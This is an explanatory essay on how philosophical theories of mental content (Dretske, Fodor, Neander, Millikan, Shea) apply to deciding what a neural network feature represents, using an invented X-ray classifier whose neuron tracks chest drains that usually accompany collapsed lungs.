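# What a Neural Network Feature Represents When a Proxy and Its Target Coincide in Training

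## A feature trained on two properties that occur together

A neural network is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from examples. Programmers choose the general form of a calculation, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers in it, called weights, until the program's outputs fit the examples. Nobody decides in advance what each part of the calculation will do. Researchers who look inside trained networks find parts that respond to recognisable things, such as curves or a cheerful tone in text, and they usually say that such a part represents the thing it responds to. This is doubtful when two properties nearly always occurred together in the training examples, because a part that responds to one will then respond to the other as well. Philosophers of mind have debated a similar problem about animals and people since the 1980s.

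Suppose a hospital trains a network to find collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a thin tube inserted between the ribs to let out the air around the lung. Most of the patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain when they are X-rayed. Collapse is the *target*, the property the engineers want the network to track. The drain is a *proxy*, a different property that occurs with the target in the training data. Real classifiers have had this problem, but the counts in the following table are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

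| | Drain | No drain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| No collapsed lung | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Fifty of the thousand scans have the target without the proxy, or the proxy without the target. These are called *dissociating inputs*. A collapse detector and a drain detector would behave identically on the other 950.

Suppose that after training, a neuron in the middle of the network is active on all 500 scans with a drain and inactive on the other 500. (Real activations vary by degree, but this example treats them as on or off.) What does that neuron represent?

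### The neuron and its possible contents

Here, *feature* means an item inside the network: a neuron, a direction in activation space (a fixed weighted mix of many neurons' activity), or an element found by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's activity as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers can measure and alter any of these items while the network runs. A feature's *content* is what it represents, and having content means that its activity can be correct or mistaken. Technical writing often doesn't distinguish a feature from its content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for a neuron or direction and for a property of the input, such as being a curve or showing the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers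 call the internal item the vehicle and distinguish it from its content. Anyone with access to the hospital's network can establish that the vehicle exists and when it is active, but this leaves open what its content is.

The network turns a scan into an answer in stages, starting from the brightness of each pixel. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The next layer of neurons does the same with those results. The last layer gives a probability *p* that the lung has collapsed. The training program compares *p* with a label, which the engineers took from the radiologist's written report, and computes a *loss*, a number that is larger the further *p* is from the label. A common choice is −log₂ *p* when the label is "collapsed" and −log₂(1 − *p*) when it is not. For a scan labeled "collapsed",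 the loss is 0.07 if *p* is 0.95 and 4.3 if *p* is 0.05.

For each weight *w* the program works out how the average loss *L* on a batch of scans would change if *w* rose slightly, and moves *w* a small step in the direction that lowers it:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. Many thousands of repetitions of this step make up training by *gradient descent*. Pixels, weights and labels enter the calculation, and lungs and tubes do not. A weight that helps to predict the label moves the same way whether it picks up the edge of a shrunken lung or the edge of a plastic tube.

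At least five contents are on offer for a feature that is active on the drain scans.

- *Collapsed lung*, the property that the engineers were after.
- *Chest drain*, which fits the feature's record exactly.
- *Collapsed lung or chest drain*, a disjunction, true of any scan that has at least one of the two.
- *Thin bright line*, the mark that a drain leaves on the image.
- *The report says collapse*, since the label is the only thing that the loss compares with the network's answer.

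The choice changes how many mistakes the feature makes. *Misrepresentation* is activity when the thing represented is absent, or silence when it is present. If every drain shows up as a bright line, nothing else does, and every report is accurate, the score on the thousand scans comes out like this:

| Content | Active on 25 drain-only scans | Silent on 25 collapse-only scans | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
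| Collapsed lung | mistaken | mistaken | 50 |
| Chest drain | correct | correct | 0 |
| Collapse or drain | correct | mistaken | 25 |
| Thin bright line | correct | correct | 0 |
| Report says collapse | mistaken | mistaken | 50 |

The activations are the same in every row. A heart monitor's wire across the chest would produce a bright line without a drain, and a radiologist who missed a small collapse would write a report that doesn't match the lung. But we can count an activation as a mistake only if we already know what the feature represents, so counting mistakes can't determine what it represents.

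### Carrying information about both

The most natural first proposal is that a feature represents whatever it correlates with. Philosophers have developed this idea into theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Fred Dretske based his 1981 account on a connection derived from the mathematical theory of information. That theory can be used to measure exactly how much an observer can learn from the neuron's activity about lungs and about drains.

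The measure is *mutual information*. It takes the uncertainty about a property before anyone looks at the feature and subtracts the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(F; X) = H(X) − H(X | F)

Uncertainty, H, is measured in bits. A yes-or-no question with even odds has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a question with a certain answer has none. Half of the thousand scans show a drain, so H(drain) is 1 bit. The feature matches the presence of a drain exactly, so knowing the feature's value removes all of that uncertainty. The feature therefore carries 1 bit of information about the drain.

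Half of the scans also show a collapse, so H(collapse) is 1 bit as well. When the feature is active, 475 scans in 500, or 95%, show a collapse, and when it is silent 5% do. In both cases the remaining uncertainty is

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.286 bits

and the feature carries 1 − 0.286, or about 0.71 bits, about collapse.

The 0.71 bits is also the amount by which detecting drains can reduce the average training loss. A network that ignored the scans and answered 50% every time would have an average loss of 1 bit. One that looked only for drains, answering 95% when it found one and 5% when it didn't, would have a loss of 0.29 bits if the reports were accurate. A drain detector therefore achieves nearly three quarters of the reduction that a perfect collapse detector could achieve on these examples.

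If a feature represents the property it carries the most information about, these counts select the drain over the collapsed lung, with 1 bit against 0.71. That result depends entirely on the fifty dissociating scans. Without them, the two properties always coincide, and the feature carries exactly 1 bit about the drain, about collapse, and about their disjunction. Even with the fifty scans, the rule does not distinguish the drain from the thin bright line, because the feature carries 1 bit about each.

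Mutual information has worse problems than failing to separate a proxy from its target. It is symmetric, so the drain carries as much information about the neuron as the neuron does about the drain, but the drain doesn't represent the neuron. It also doesn't distinguish a feature that is active on every scan with a drain from one that is active on every scan *without* a drain, since both carry 1 bit about drains. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point with a person who puts on glasses that flip the image. When she reaches to the left for a cup on her right, her visual system seems to have misrepresented where the cup is, yet her visual states carry as much information about its position as anyone else's.

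Baker and colleagues think scientists can reasonably use "representation" for states that carry information, because this usage lets engineers study the mathematical properties of a layer without first settling a philosophical dispute. But they argue that it gives no principle for identifying errors and, in general, no clear answer to what a given state represents. For example, certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. If carrying information is enough, such a cell represents an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and surface texture, all at once.

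### The disjunction problem

The philosopher Jerry Fodor built an argument on this weakness. Suppose a person has a mental symbol that means *horse*, and one night a cow in a dark field causes the symbol to come up in her mind. We would normally say that she mistook the cow for a horse. But if a symbol means whatever reliably causes it, and cows in the dark reliably cause this one, then the symbol means *horse or cow in the dark*, and she was right. This is called the *disjunction problem*, because the "or" in the symbol's meaning turns her mistake into a correct judgment. *Naturalizing Content*, by Boghossian, gives a similar example with a cow that looks deceptively like a horse, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a fox that someone takes for a dog in poor light.

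Fodor (1984) describes the general problem in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*. S causes some activations of a state R, and T causes others. If correlation determines content, R represents whatever it correlates with best, which is "S or T" rather than either one alone. The activations caused by T, which were supposed to be errors, then count as correct.

Suppose that the X-ray network also contains a second neuron, active on all 525 scans that show a collapse, a drain or both. This neuron carries about 0.85 bits about collapse and, by the symmetry of the table, the same about the drain. It carries 0.998 bits about the disjunction "collapse or drain", which is all the uncertainty there is. If the neuron represents collapse, 25 of its activations are mistakes. Under the rule of best correlation, it represents the disjunction instead, and none of its activations are mistakes. If next month's scans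 included a heart monitor's wire that also activated the neuron, the rule would add wires to the disjunction, so those activations would not count as mistakes either. Fodor observes that correlations can be stronger or weaker, but that "there is no sense to the notion of a miscorrelation".

Dretske replied by separating the period of learning from what comes after. During learning, a teacher takes care that the symbol occurs only with the right things, and the correlation established in that period fixes the symbol's content. If anything else triggers the symbol later, that is an error. For the classifier, this would mean that the training scans fix what the feature represents, and that activity on an odd scan after release counts as a mistake.

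Fodor thinks the line between learning and later use is unprincipled, but his main objection is that Dretske's proposal fails even if the line is granted. Suppose a learner produces R only in response to S during training. Later, a T causes R. Since T is enough to produce R now, it would also have been enough during training if one had appeared. Dretske's notion of correlation covers what would have happened as well as what did. So training established a correlation between R and "S or T", and the later response to T is correct.

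The hospital's case is harder for Dretske than Fodor's. Fodor grants him a training period in which S occurred and T did not. In the X-ray data, 95% of the scans with a collapsed lung showed a drain from the start, so the learning period does not favour the collapsed lung over the drain as what the feature represents, even if we ignore counterfactuals.

Fodor also considers a better reply on Dretske's behalf. If a T had caused R during training, the teacher would have corrected the response, but would not have corrected a response to S. That difference could mark the response to T as the error. Fodor rejects this reply because it makes content depend on what the teacher intends to reward. Intentions are themselves about things, and the theory was meant to explain how anything can be about anything. His objection applies less strongly to gradient descent, which calculates corrections without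 anyone intending anything at the time. It still applies in part, because the labels used in that calculation come from radiologists who meant *collapse* when they wrote it.

Another repair counts only the causes that operate in normal conditions, with good light and a clear view. This excludes the cow in the field but not the drain, which is clearly visible on ordinary scans. It also does not settle whether the feature represents the drain or the bright line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem with dogs. Even in the best light, a dog triggers the symbol through an image on the retina, so normal conditions do not exclude the image. The encyclopedia concludes that no causal theory has won general agreement as a way to separate the causes that fix content from the rest, at least without using notions such as meaning.

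### When two networks agree

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply the disjunction problem to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a prominent claim about large networks. Huh and colleagues, who proposed the hypothesis in 2024, argued that as networks become more capable, their internal representations grow more alike, even between a network trained on images and one trained on text, because they all approximate the structure of the same underlying reality.

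The evidence comes from comparing tables of similarities. A researcher feeds both networks matched inputs, such as photographs and their captions, and records how similar each network's internal activity is for every pair of inputs. One standard score for how well the two tables match is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1.

Landau and Keren object that a high score shows that two systems organise their inputs similarly, but doesn't explain why an internal state in either system has one content rather than another. They accept that the hypothesis can be read modestly, as a claim about shared statistical structure, but they resist inferring from this that networks are recovering the structure of reality. They write that the same evidence fits the weaker conclusion that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

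The X-ray data support them. Suppose one network has a single feature that is active exactly on the collapse scans, and another has a single feature that is active exactly on the drain scans. By stipulation, the two features track different things. For single features, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation coefficient, which is 0.9 on the thousand scans, so the score is 0.81. Without the scans that show only a collapse or only a drain, the score is 1. Two networks can therefore align perfectly on a set of inputs even when one detects a disease and the other detects its treatment.

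Landau and Keren also infer from a technical result that the disjunction problem has practical consequences. They report that the number of possible spurious correlations between a network's activations and the properties under study grows with the size of the network, which makes it unclear which activations contribute to content. The result itself is narrower, because it concerns the similarity between one network's activations and another's. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that wider and deeper networks can appear more similar by chance. Width matters because, for two unrelated representations with *d* dimensions each and *n* test inputs, the CKA that arises by chance grows roughly as *d*/*n*. Some of the networks in question had eight dimensions for every input. Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one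 network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which improves by chance as the number of layer pairs rises.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing, so that photographs were matched with the wrong captions, and repeated the whole procedure, including the search over layers. They then counted only the part of the real score that exceeded a high threshold set from the shuffled scores. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 for a local measure, which is based only on whether the same inputs are nearest neighbours in both networks. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods, a weaker claim that they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis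 and present as a refinement of the original. Landau and Keren describe what survived as local, task-relevant structure, though the experiments measured only whether it was local, not whether it was relevant to a task.

The loss of the global trend is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can cause this loss, because the chance level of a maximum over layers grows with the effective dimension of the representations. On one family of language models, the correction changed a trend of 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, and prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had, the corrected trend kept its original sign. They regard global convergence as an open question.

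The technical result matters less to the question of content than Landau and Keren suggest. Shuffling corrects for similarity that would appear even between unrelated systems. When the scans of one of the two single-feature networks are shuffled, the average CKA drops from 0.81 to about 0.001, so nearly all of the original similarity remains after the correction. Drains and collapsed lungs occur together because doctors put drains into people with collapsed lungs. A real correlation like this produces the disjunction problem as readily as a spurious one, whichever side is right about convergence, so Landau and Keren's argument stands without the technical result.

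### Room for error

Many philosophers hold that something is a representation only if it can misrepresent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains why, using the example of a representation that applies to all cats and only to cats. Applying it to a dog when labelling what one sees must count as a mistake, because otherwise the representation would apply to dogs too. Giving a state a definite content therefore involves specifying which of its uses are wrong.

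Boghossian therefore holds that any adequate causal theory of meaning must solve the disjunction problem. The theory must distinguish the things a symbol applies to from the other things that can cause its use, without presupposing meanings or intentions. Uses with those other causes can then count as false. In the X-ray example, the theory must determine whether activity on the 25 drain-only scans is a mistake and, if so, which fact makes it one, rather than merely allow that mistakes happen.

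The engineers' disappointment does not obviously settle whether the neuron represents the drain or the collapsed lung. When the network reports a collapse in a patient who has a drain and a healthy lung, its output is wrong according to the label, but the neuron may still be right. If the neuron represents the drain, it was correct, and the error lies in the later layers, which inferred a collapse from the drain. If it represents collapse, the neuron was wrong, and the later layers processed its signal correctly. The output is wrong in both cases, so the label cannot be used to tell them apart.

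Fodor compares a thermometer with a coin in his pocket. The length of the thermometer's column varies with air temperature, and the reading is wrong if there is air in the tube. The coin's diameter varies with both air temperature and his body temperature, but he sees no grounds for saying that it represents one of these and misrepresents it when the other interferes. On his account, the thermometer can be wrong because it is *for* measuring something. Selection-based theories of content try to use such functions to supply the standard of error that correlation lacks.

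## How selection-based theories assign content

Selection-based theories of content, which philosophers also call *teleosemantics*, usually define an item's *function* as the effect that explains why evolution, learning or some similar process kept the item. Every healthy heart, for example, both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping helped animals to survive and reproduce, so only the pumping explains why animals still have hearts. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and the noise is a side effect. Philosophers say that there was selection *for* pumping, because pumping caused the success.

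An item has its function because of its history, so it keeps the function even when it can no longer perform it. A stopped heart has failed because it still has the function of pumping blood. A stone doesn't pump blood either, but it hasn't failed, since it never had that function. Selection-based theories treat misrepresentation as a failure of the same general kind. Saying that hearts have the function of pumping describes what past hearts did and what came of it. Karen Neander, the philosopher who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on these theories, stresses that this makes no claim about what hearts ought to do.

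Selection-based theories have to specify which processes can give an item a function. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there, and X is there because it does Z. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, repeats a well-known objection to this definition, in which a gas hose goes on leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes close enough to fix it. The leak meets Wright's conditions, but poisoning people is not its function. Later theories therefore name particular processes, usually natural selection and some forms of learning. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* adds deliberate design. An item can also get its function from the device that made it, and Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, calls this a *derived proper function*. For example, if an octopus produces a skin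 pattern that no octopus has had before, the pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, because the mechanism that produced it has that function.

Whether gradient descent belongs on the list is open to dispute, but suppose for now that it does.

### What the frog's eye tells the frog

A frog flicks out its tongue at any small, dark thing that moves in front of it. In the frog's habitat these things are often flies, which are food. Certain cells in the frog's eye become active when such a thing passes, and they could represent a small, dark, moving thing, a fly, or food. If the frog snaps at a drifting speck of dirt, the cells have misrepresented the speck only if they represent flies or food.

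Neander points out that the frog's detector helped ancestral frogs through a series of steps. It responded to small, dark, moving things, which let the frogs catch them, and the catch fed the frogs. Every step contributed to survival, so none is a side effect, and the distinction between pumping and thumping can't pick out the one that determines the content. A theory of content has to add a rule for that, and Dretske, Neander, Millikan and Shea add different ones.

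### Dretske's recruited indicators

Dretske starts from a strict notion of carrying information. A state R *indicates* a condition C if, given certain background conditions, C is certain whenever R occurs:

P(C | R) = 1

His example is a doorbell. If the bell rings only when a person presses the button, its ringing indicates that someone is at the door. If people made doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels started to ring them, the ringing would no longer indicate that a person was there.

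Indication alone can't explain misrepresentation, because R can't indicate C when C is absent. Dretske explains it by appealing to function. Suppose an animal has an internal state that is active when there is a peanut on its left. When the animal reaches left while the state is active, it gets the peanut, and the reward strengthens the link between the state and the movement. Learning has *recruited* the state to control the reach. Each later activation sets off a reach to the left, and Dretske calls this activation the *triggering cause* of the movement. The *structuring cause* is the earlier fact that the state indicated a peanut on the left, which explains why the state came to control this movement. On Dretske's theory, the state represents the condition it was recruited for indicating, so it misrepresents if it later becomes active when there is no peanut on the left.

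In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) argues that Dretske faces a dilemma. If indication requires a probability of exactly 1, a state can't make mistakes while the animal is learning, but real learners often do. If a lower probability is enough, the state indicates many things at once. A state that controls a bird's pecking might indicate "housefly", "fly", "prey" and "small, dark, moving speck", each to a different degree. Reinforcement learning is sensitive only to how well stimuli correlate with rewards, and all four correlate with reward to some extent.

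Dretske saw a related problem in ocean bacteria that die in oxygen-rich water. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which leads them down to sediment without oxygen. Someone who holds a bar magnet above them can draw them up into water that kills them. This looks like misrepresentation if the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free sediment, but not if their function is to indicate the local magnetic field. Dretske thought either description was plausible. In 1986 he answered that a creature represents a distant thing, rather than the nearby cues for it, only if it can keep learning new ways to detect that thing. There is then no fixed list of cues that its internal state could represent instead. Barry Loewer replied that learning ends at death, and the list is then complete. For a network, the list would be complete as soon as the engineers stopped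 changing its weights.

### Neander's producers

The part of a system that makes a representation is its *producer*, and the part that acts on it is its *consumer*. Neander looks for content in the work of the producer. To respond to something, in her sense, is to do something because that thing caused it, and a visual system can have the function of responding to red by going into a certain state. She states the theory for sensory states, in two conditions. A state R represents C, and not something nearer to the senses on the causal path from C to R, if

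- selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C; and
- where selection also favoured producing R in response to the nearer thing, it did so because this was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

The second condition concerns the light that travels from an object to the eye. The frog's visual system responds to that light as a way of responding to the object, and not the other way around.

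Neander concludes that the frog's cells represent something small, dark and moving. The cells aren't sensitive to nutrients, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that a system never had. Dark specks were often nutritious, which explains why the response was useful, but Neander treats this as background and not as part of the content. The same reasoning seems to exclude *fly*, since the cells respond the same way to other things that look like flies.

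On Neander's theory, the frog makes few mistakes. When it snaps at a speck of dirt, its eye has correctly represented a small, dark, moving thing. The theory still allows for error. A frog with an injured thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs. A person's visual system can also signal red when nothing red is there, because of colour blindness, a contrast illusion or unusual viewing conditions. Neander thinks that *small, dark, moving thing* is the right content for vision science because, according to the standard theories there, an animal represents a thing's visible surface before anything hidden, such as its food value.

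### Millikan's consumers

Ruth Millikan looks instead at the consumer of a signal. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover. The beaver that slaps is the producer, and the beavers that dive are the consumers. When the signal is inside a single animal, the consumer is another part of that animal, such as the frog's prey-catching system.

Millikan first identifies the consumer's function, which for the prey-catching system is to feed the frog. She then considers the past occasions on which such systems performed that function and so helped to preserve systems of their kind. Finally, she asks what had to be true of the world when the state was active for the consumer to succeed as it did. Snapping fed the frog only when there was food where it snapped, so the state represents food. Millikan calls such a condition *Normal*, capitalized to show that she doesn't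 mean "usual". Food had to be present often enough for the system to benefit, even if it was absent on most occasions. When the frog snaps at a speck of dirt, its cells misrepresent the speck as food, however common such specks are.

Critics reply that success depended on much more than food. A frog also needs oxygen and gravity, and a meal does it no good if the fly carries a disease or a crow is standing nearby. Millikan can exclude oxygen and gravity, because she counts only conditions that vary with the state. Richard Hall's objection about diseases and crows is harder to answer. If the content has to rule out everything that could have spoiled the meal, it becomes something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby", which is an implausible thing for a frog's eye to represent.

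Paul Pietroski invented an animal, the kimu, as a counterexample to Millikan's theory. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red. They enjoy being in this state, so each morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the rising sun or at red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. B represents red on Neander's theory and the absence of snorf on Millikan's, and Millikan accepts a result of this kind. Pietroski thinks an experiment could support his objection, because the kimu would eagerly approach a red flag planted among a crowd of snorf.

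We can't use the flag to decide between the theories, because the kimu would behave identically under either one. Neander and Millikan agree that red causes B. Neander would say that B was right about the flag, while Millikan could say that B had misrepresented a dangerous place as a safe one. Millikan argues that animals must be able to represent properties that can't cause a sensory state. Food value is invisible, for example, yet it would be odd to deny that a tortoise can represent food ahead.

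### Causing and covarying

In Neander's theory, C has to cause R. Other informational theories require only that R have the function of *covarying* with C, so that R tends to occur when C is present, whether or not C causes it. The nutrients in a fly don't activate the frog's cells, but the cells tend to be active when nutrients are present. A covariation theory can therefore allow *food* as a content where Neander's theory can't.

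Collier's master's thesis, *Seeing Past Causes*, defends covariation against Neander by arguing that a causal theory can't fully explain behaviour. The frog's response to dark specks explains why it snaps but not why snapping feeds it. Covariation has the opposite problem, because it can assign several contents to one state. Collier accepts this and argues that the different contents serve different explanatory purposes.

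Millikan objects that no system has the function of covarying, because a correlation is a fact about all occurrences of a type of state, including those in other individuals. One person's visual system can't have the function of ensuring that another person's signals red only when red is there. She grants that visual systems produce states that carry information when they work properly, but denies that this is their function, just as thumping isn't the function of hearts. Neander notes that this argument doesn't apply to a causal theory, since each visual system can itself respond to red. The argument also seems weaker for a single trained network, where every activation of a neuron occurs in the same system.

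### Shea's task functions

Shea thinks the division between producer and consumer does not hold in brains, where signals pass through many layers and loop back, so he defines content without it. He starts with what the whole system achieves. An output is a *task function* if the system produces it robustly, meaning across a range of inputs and conditions, and some process has stabilized it. That process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the output's contribution to keeping the organism alive. Deliberate design can take the place of stabilization, but Shea sets design aside because it depends on what the designer has in mind.

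Shea then turns to correlations between the system's internal states and the world. One state usually correlates with many conditions, and most of these correlations don't fix its content. The ones that do are those that explain how the system performs its task functions, by showing how its internal steps form an algorithm for performing them, without relying on a further correlation. He calls these correlations *unmediated explanatory information*.

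The activity of the frog's cells correlates with little black things. This correlation helps explain how frogs survived, but only together with the fact that little black things tend to be nutritious flying objects. The cells' activity also correlates with nutritious flying objects, and that correlation explains survival without the extra step. On Shea's account, the cells therefore represent nutritious flying objects, which is close to Millikan's view.

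Shea reaches a different conclusion about ALCOVE, a small artificial neural network from psychology. He supposes that someone has trained it to sort objects into box A or box B. Its input units respond to features such as brightness and size. Each unit in the middle, or *hidden*, layer becomes active for one particular object, and the output units correspond to the two categories. The activity of a hidden unit correlates with an object's visual features, with its being that particular object, and with its belonging to category A. Correct sorting depends on the category, but Shea holds that the hidden unit represents the particular object, because a sequence from features to object to category explains how the network finds its answer. Describing the sequence as features to category to category would leave out a step that the network takes.

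Shea also offers a fallible test, which considers how performance would change if the correlation between a state and some condition were stronger or weaker and everything else stayed the same. The condition for which a stronger correlation most improves performance and a weaker one most harms it is a good candidate for the content. The test is inconclusive for ALCOVE's hidden units. If a unit confuses two objects in the same category, the network still puts them in the right box, so a stronger correlation with the object helps no more than a stronger correlation with the category. Shea then uses the algorithm to decide between the two.

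### The neuron that is active when there is a drain

None of these philosophers discusses the X-ray network from the invented hospital, so the results below come from applying their definitions to it. The neuron is active on the 500 scans with a drain, and 475 of those also show a collapsed lung. A theory based on the producer should imply that the neuron represents the drain, because the drain activates it. A theory based on the consumer should imply that it represents the collapsed lung, because a collapse makes the network's answer right.

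When the neuron is active, the probability of a drain is 1 and the probability of a collapse is 0.95. On Dretske's strict definition, the neuron therefore indicates the drain and not the collapse. It also indicates the thin bright line and "collapse or drain", which are both certain when it is active. On the weaker definition, the collapse is a strong candidate for what the neuron represents, since the neuron helped the network only because drains accompanied collapses.

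**Neander.** The neuron doesn't activate on the 25 scans that show a collapse without a drain, which suggests that it responds to drains. Neander's second condition then favours the drain over the bright line, because responding to the line is a means of responding to the drain. But the collapse is also a cause of the activation. The lung collapsed, so a doctor inserted a drain, which left a line on the scan, and the line activated the neuron. Training favoured a response to drains because it was a way of responding to collapses. The neuron therefore represents the collapse, by the same condition that favours the object over the light it reflects.

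Neander could resist this result by excluding causal paths that run through a doctor's decision, but the two conditions don't exclude them. Her frog and the kimu are different because the target doesn't cause the proxy in either case. Food value doesn't make a fly dark, and the absence of snorf doesn't make the sun red. A similar case would be a hospital logo that appeared on most of the collapse scans only because the engineers had collected those scans from one site. The collapse would not have caused the logo, so Neander's theory would assign the content *logo*. A producer theory therefore assigns the proxy as content when the proxy merely accompanies the target, but it may assign the target when the target causes the proxy.

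The causal requirement does exclude one candidate, *the report says collapse*. The neuron's activity covaries with what the radiologist's report says, but the report doesn't cause the activity, because the network's only input is the scan. A theory based on covariation doesn't have this reason to exclude that candidate.

On Millikan's theory, the neuron represents collapse, as expected, if the consumer is everything after the neuron and its function is to give answers that match the label. Compared with always answering 50%, answering 95% when the neuron was active lowered the loss by about 0.93 bits on each of the 475 scans with both a drain and a collapse, and raised it by about 3.3 bits on each of the 25 scans with a drain alone. All the benefit of being active therefore came from scans with a collapse.

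However, the loss depends on the label, not on the actual condition of the lung. If a radiologist had written "collapse" by mistake, the neuron's activity would have lowered the loss on that scan too, so *the report says collapse* fits the history at least as well. The choice of consumer also matters. Neander points out that the part of the frog that turns its body towards prey is a consumer too, and that its function could be described as turning towards food or towards small, dark, moving things. Suppose that a neuron in the network's next layer finds the edge of the lung by ignoring lines that belong to tubes. This second neuron works properly only if the first neuron's activity coincides with drains. If we treat the second neuron as the consumer, Millikan's method gives *drain*.

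Suppose the network's task function is to flag patients with collapsed lungs. Shea's reasoning about the frog implies that the neuron represents collapse, because its correlation with drains explains the network's success only when combined with the correlation between drains and collapses. But his reasoning about ALCOVE implies that the neuron represents the drain, because a sequence from line to drain to collapse explains more than one from line to collapse to collapse. One difference from ALCOVE favours collapse, which is that an object's identity determines its category in ALCOVE's task, whereas a drain makes a collapse only 95% likely.

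Shea's test also favours collapse if the network's answer depends on this neuron alone. The neuron already matches the drains perfectly, and the network is right on 950 of the 1,000 scans. If the neuron matched the collapses instead, the network would be right on all of them. But if the engineers had also trained the network to report drains, and it used the same neuron for that, the change would make it worse at reporting them, and *drain* would become the better candidate.

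| Theory | Frog's cells | X-ray neuron | What could change the X-ray result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske, strict indication | Small, dark, moving thing (also *fly*, if every such thing was one) | Drain, bright line, or "collapse or drain" | Removing the drain-only scans, which would let *collapse* back in |
| Dretske, weak indication | Undecided | Undecided, with *collapse* included | A rule for choosing among correlations |
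| Neander | Small, dark, moving thing | Collapse, if causes that act through the doctor count; otherwise drain | A proxy that the target didn't cause |
| Covariation | Several, including *food* | Several, including *the report says collapse* | The purpose of the explanation |
| Millikan | Food | Collapse, or *the report says collapse* | Choosing an earlier layer as the consumer, which can give *drain* |
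| Shea | Nutritious flying object | Collapse on the frog reasoning, drain on the ALCOVE reasoning | Other tasks or steps that use the neuron |

Contrary to the expected split, Neander's producer theory can therefore assign the target as the neuron's content, and Millikan's consumer theory can assign the proxy. The result depends on how the proxy came to occur with the target and on what the rest of the network does with the neuron.

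### Rupert's objection to success

Millikan's and Shea's theories favour the collapsed lung largely because the network's success depends on it. Rupert (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a commentary that shares its title with Shea's book, objects to giving success this role. He argues that cognitive scientists try to explain departures from a null hypothesis, the assumption that two things are unrelated. For example, the text someone reads correlates with her later answers to questions about it, and researchers look for the mechanism. They can explain the correlation without calling the answers a success or a failure, though a parent might describe them that way. It is also sometimes hard to say whether a response is a success, as when people who have seen "stamp" too briefly to notice it become more likely to write "lamp" when they list pieces of furniture.

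Shea might reply that success is relative to a person's goals, but goals already have content, so this would be circular. He might appeal to biological needs instead, but Rupert sees no clear way to connect needs such as food and shelter to the doodles on his notebook. A more promising reply would count a step as successful if it computes a particular mathematical function correctly. Rupert doubts that brains compute precise and stable functions often enough for this to work.

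The objection is weaker against a trained classifier. The training program scores every answer, and those scores helped to cause the weights, so success is part of the explanation, not a description that an observer adds later. Rupert also grants that a causal explanation of how behaviour became stable might fix content in roughly Shea's way, even without the emphasis on success. He would treat the strength of the past link between a state and each property as a statistical variable, and ask how much of the variation in behaviour each variable accounts for. A simplified version for the X-ray network compares the properties directly. If the answer depends only on the neuron, the drain accounts for all the variation in the network's answers across the thousand scans, and the collapse for 81% of it. The drain's share is larger, but this measure doesn't determine which property the neuron represents.

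## Whether gradient descent gives a feature a function

Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, usually decide what a feature represents by finding what it correlates with. In the dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, John Wentworth and Steve Petersen argue that this can't account for mistakes. They apply Fodor's example of the cow in the dark to an image network, where a cow at night sometimes activates the vector for horses. A researcher who relies on correlation will conclude that the vector has several meanings, when the network has made an error. Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, infers that researchers should study the selection pressures in training to learn what the vector was optimised for, as well as what it does. He doesn't necessarily think this is the right approach, but offers it as evidence that the problem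 isn't hopeless.

The proposal works only if training can give a feature a function. Philosophers developed selection-based theories mainly for animals, and a network's training differs from evolution in ways that might matter. Gradient descent alters one network instead of choosing among many. Training scores the network's answer, not its parts, and the score depends on a label or on the next word of a text. A network may also go through several kinds of training, each with a different standard of success.

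### One network, changed in small steps

Natural selection works on variants. Frogs with slightly different eyes catch different numbers of flies, and those that catch more tend to leave more offspring. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts a single network. It changes each weight according to the calculated slope of the loss, without running a second network for comparison.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe training as a form of artificial selection because weights that reduce prediction error are more likely to stay. They note that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent moves weights towards lower loss, but they consider this difference irrelevant because both processes supply a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

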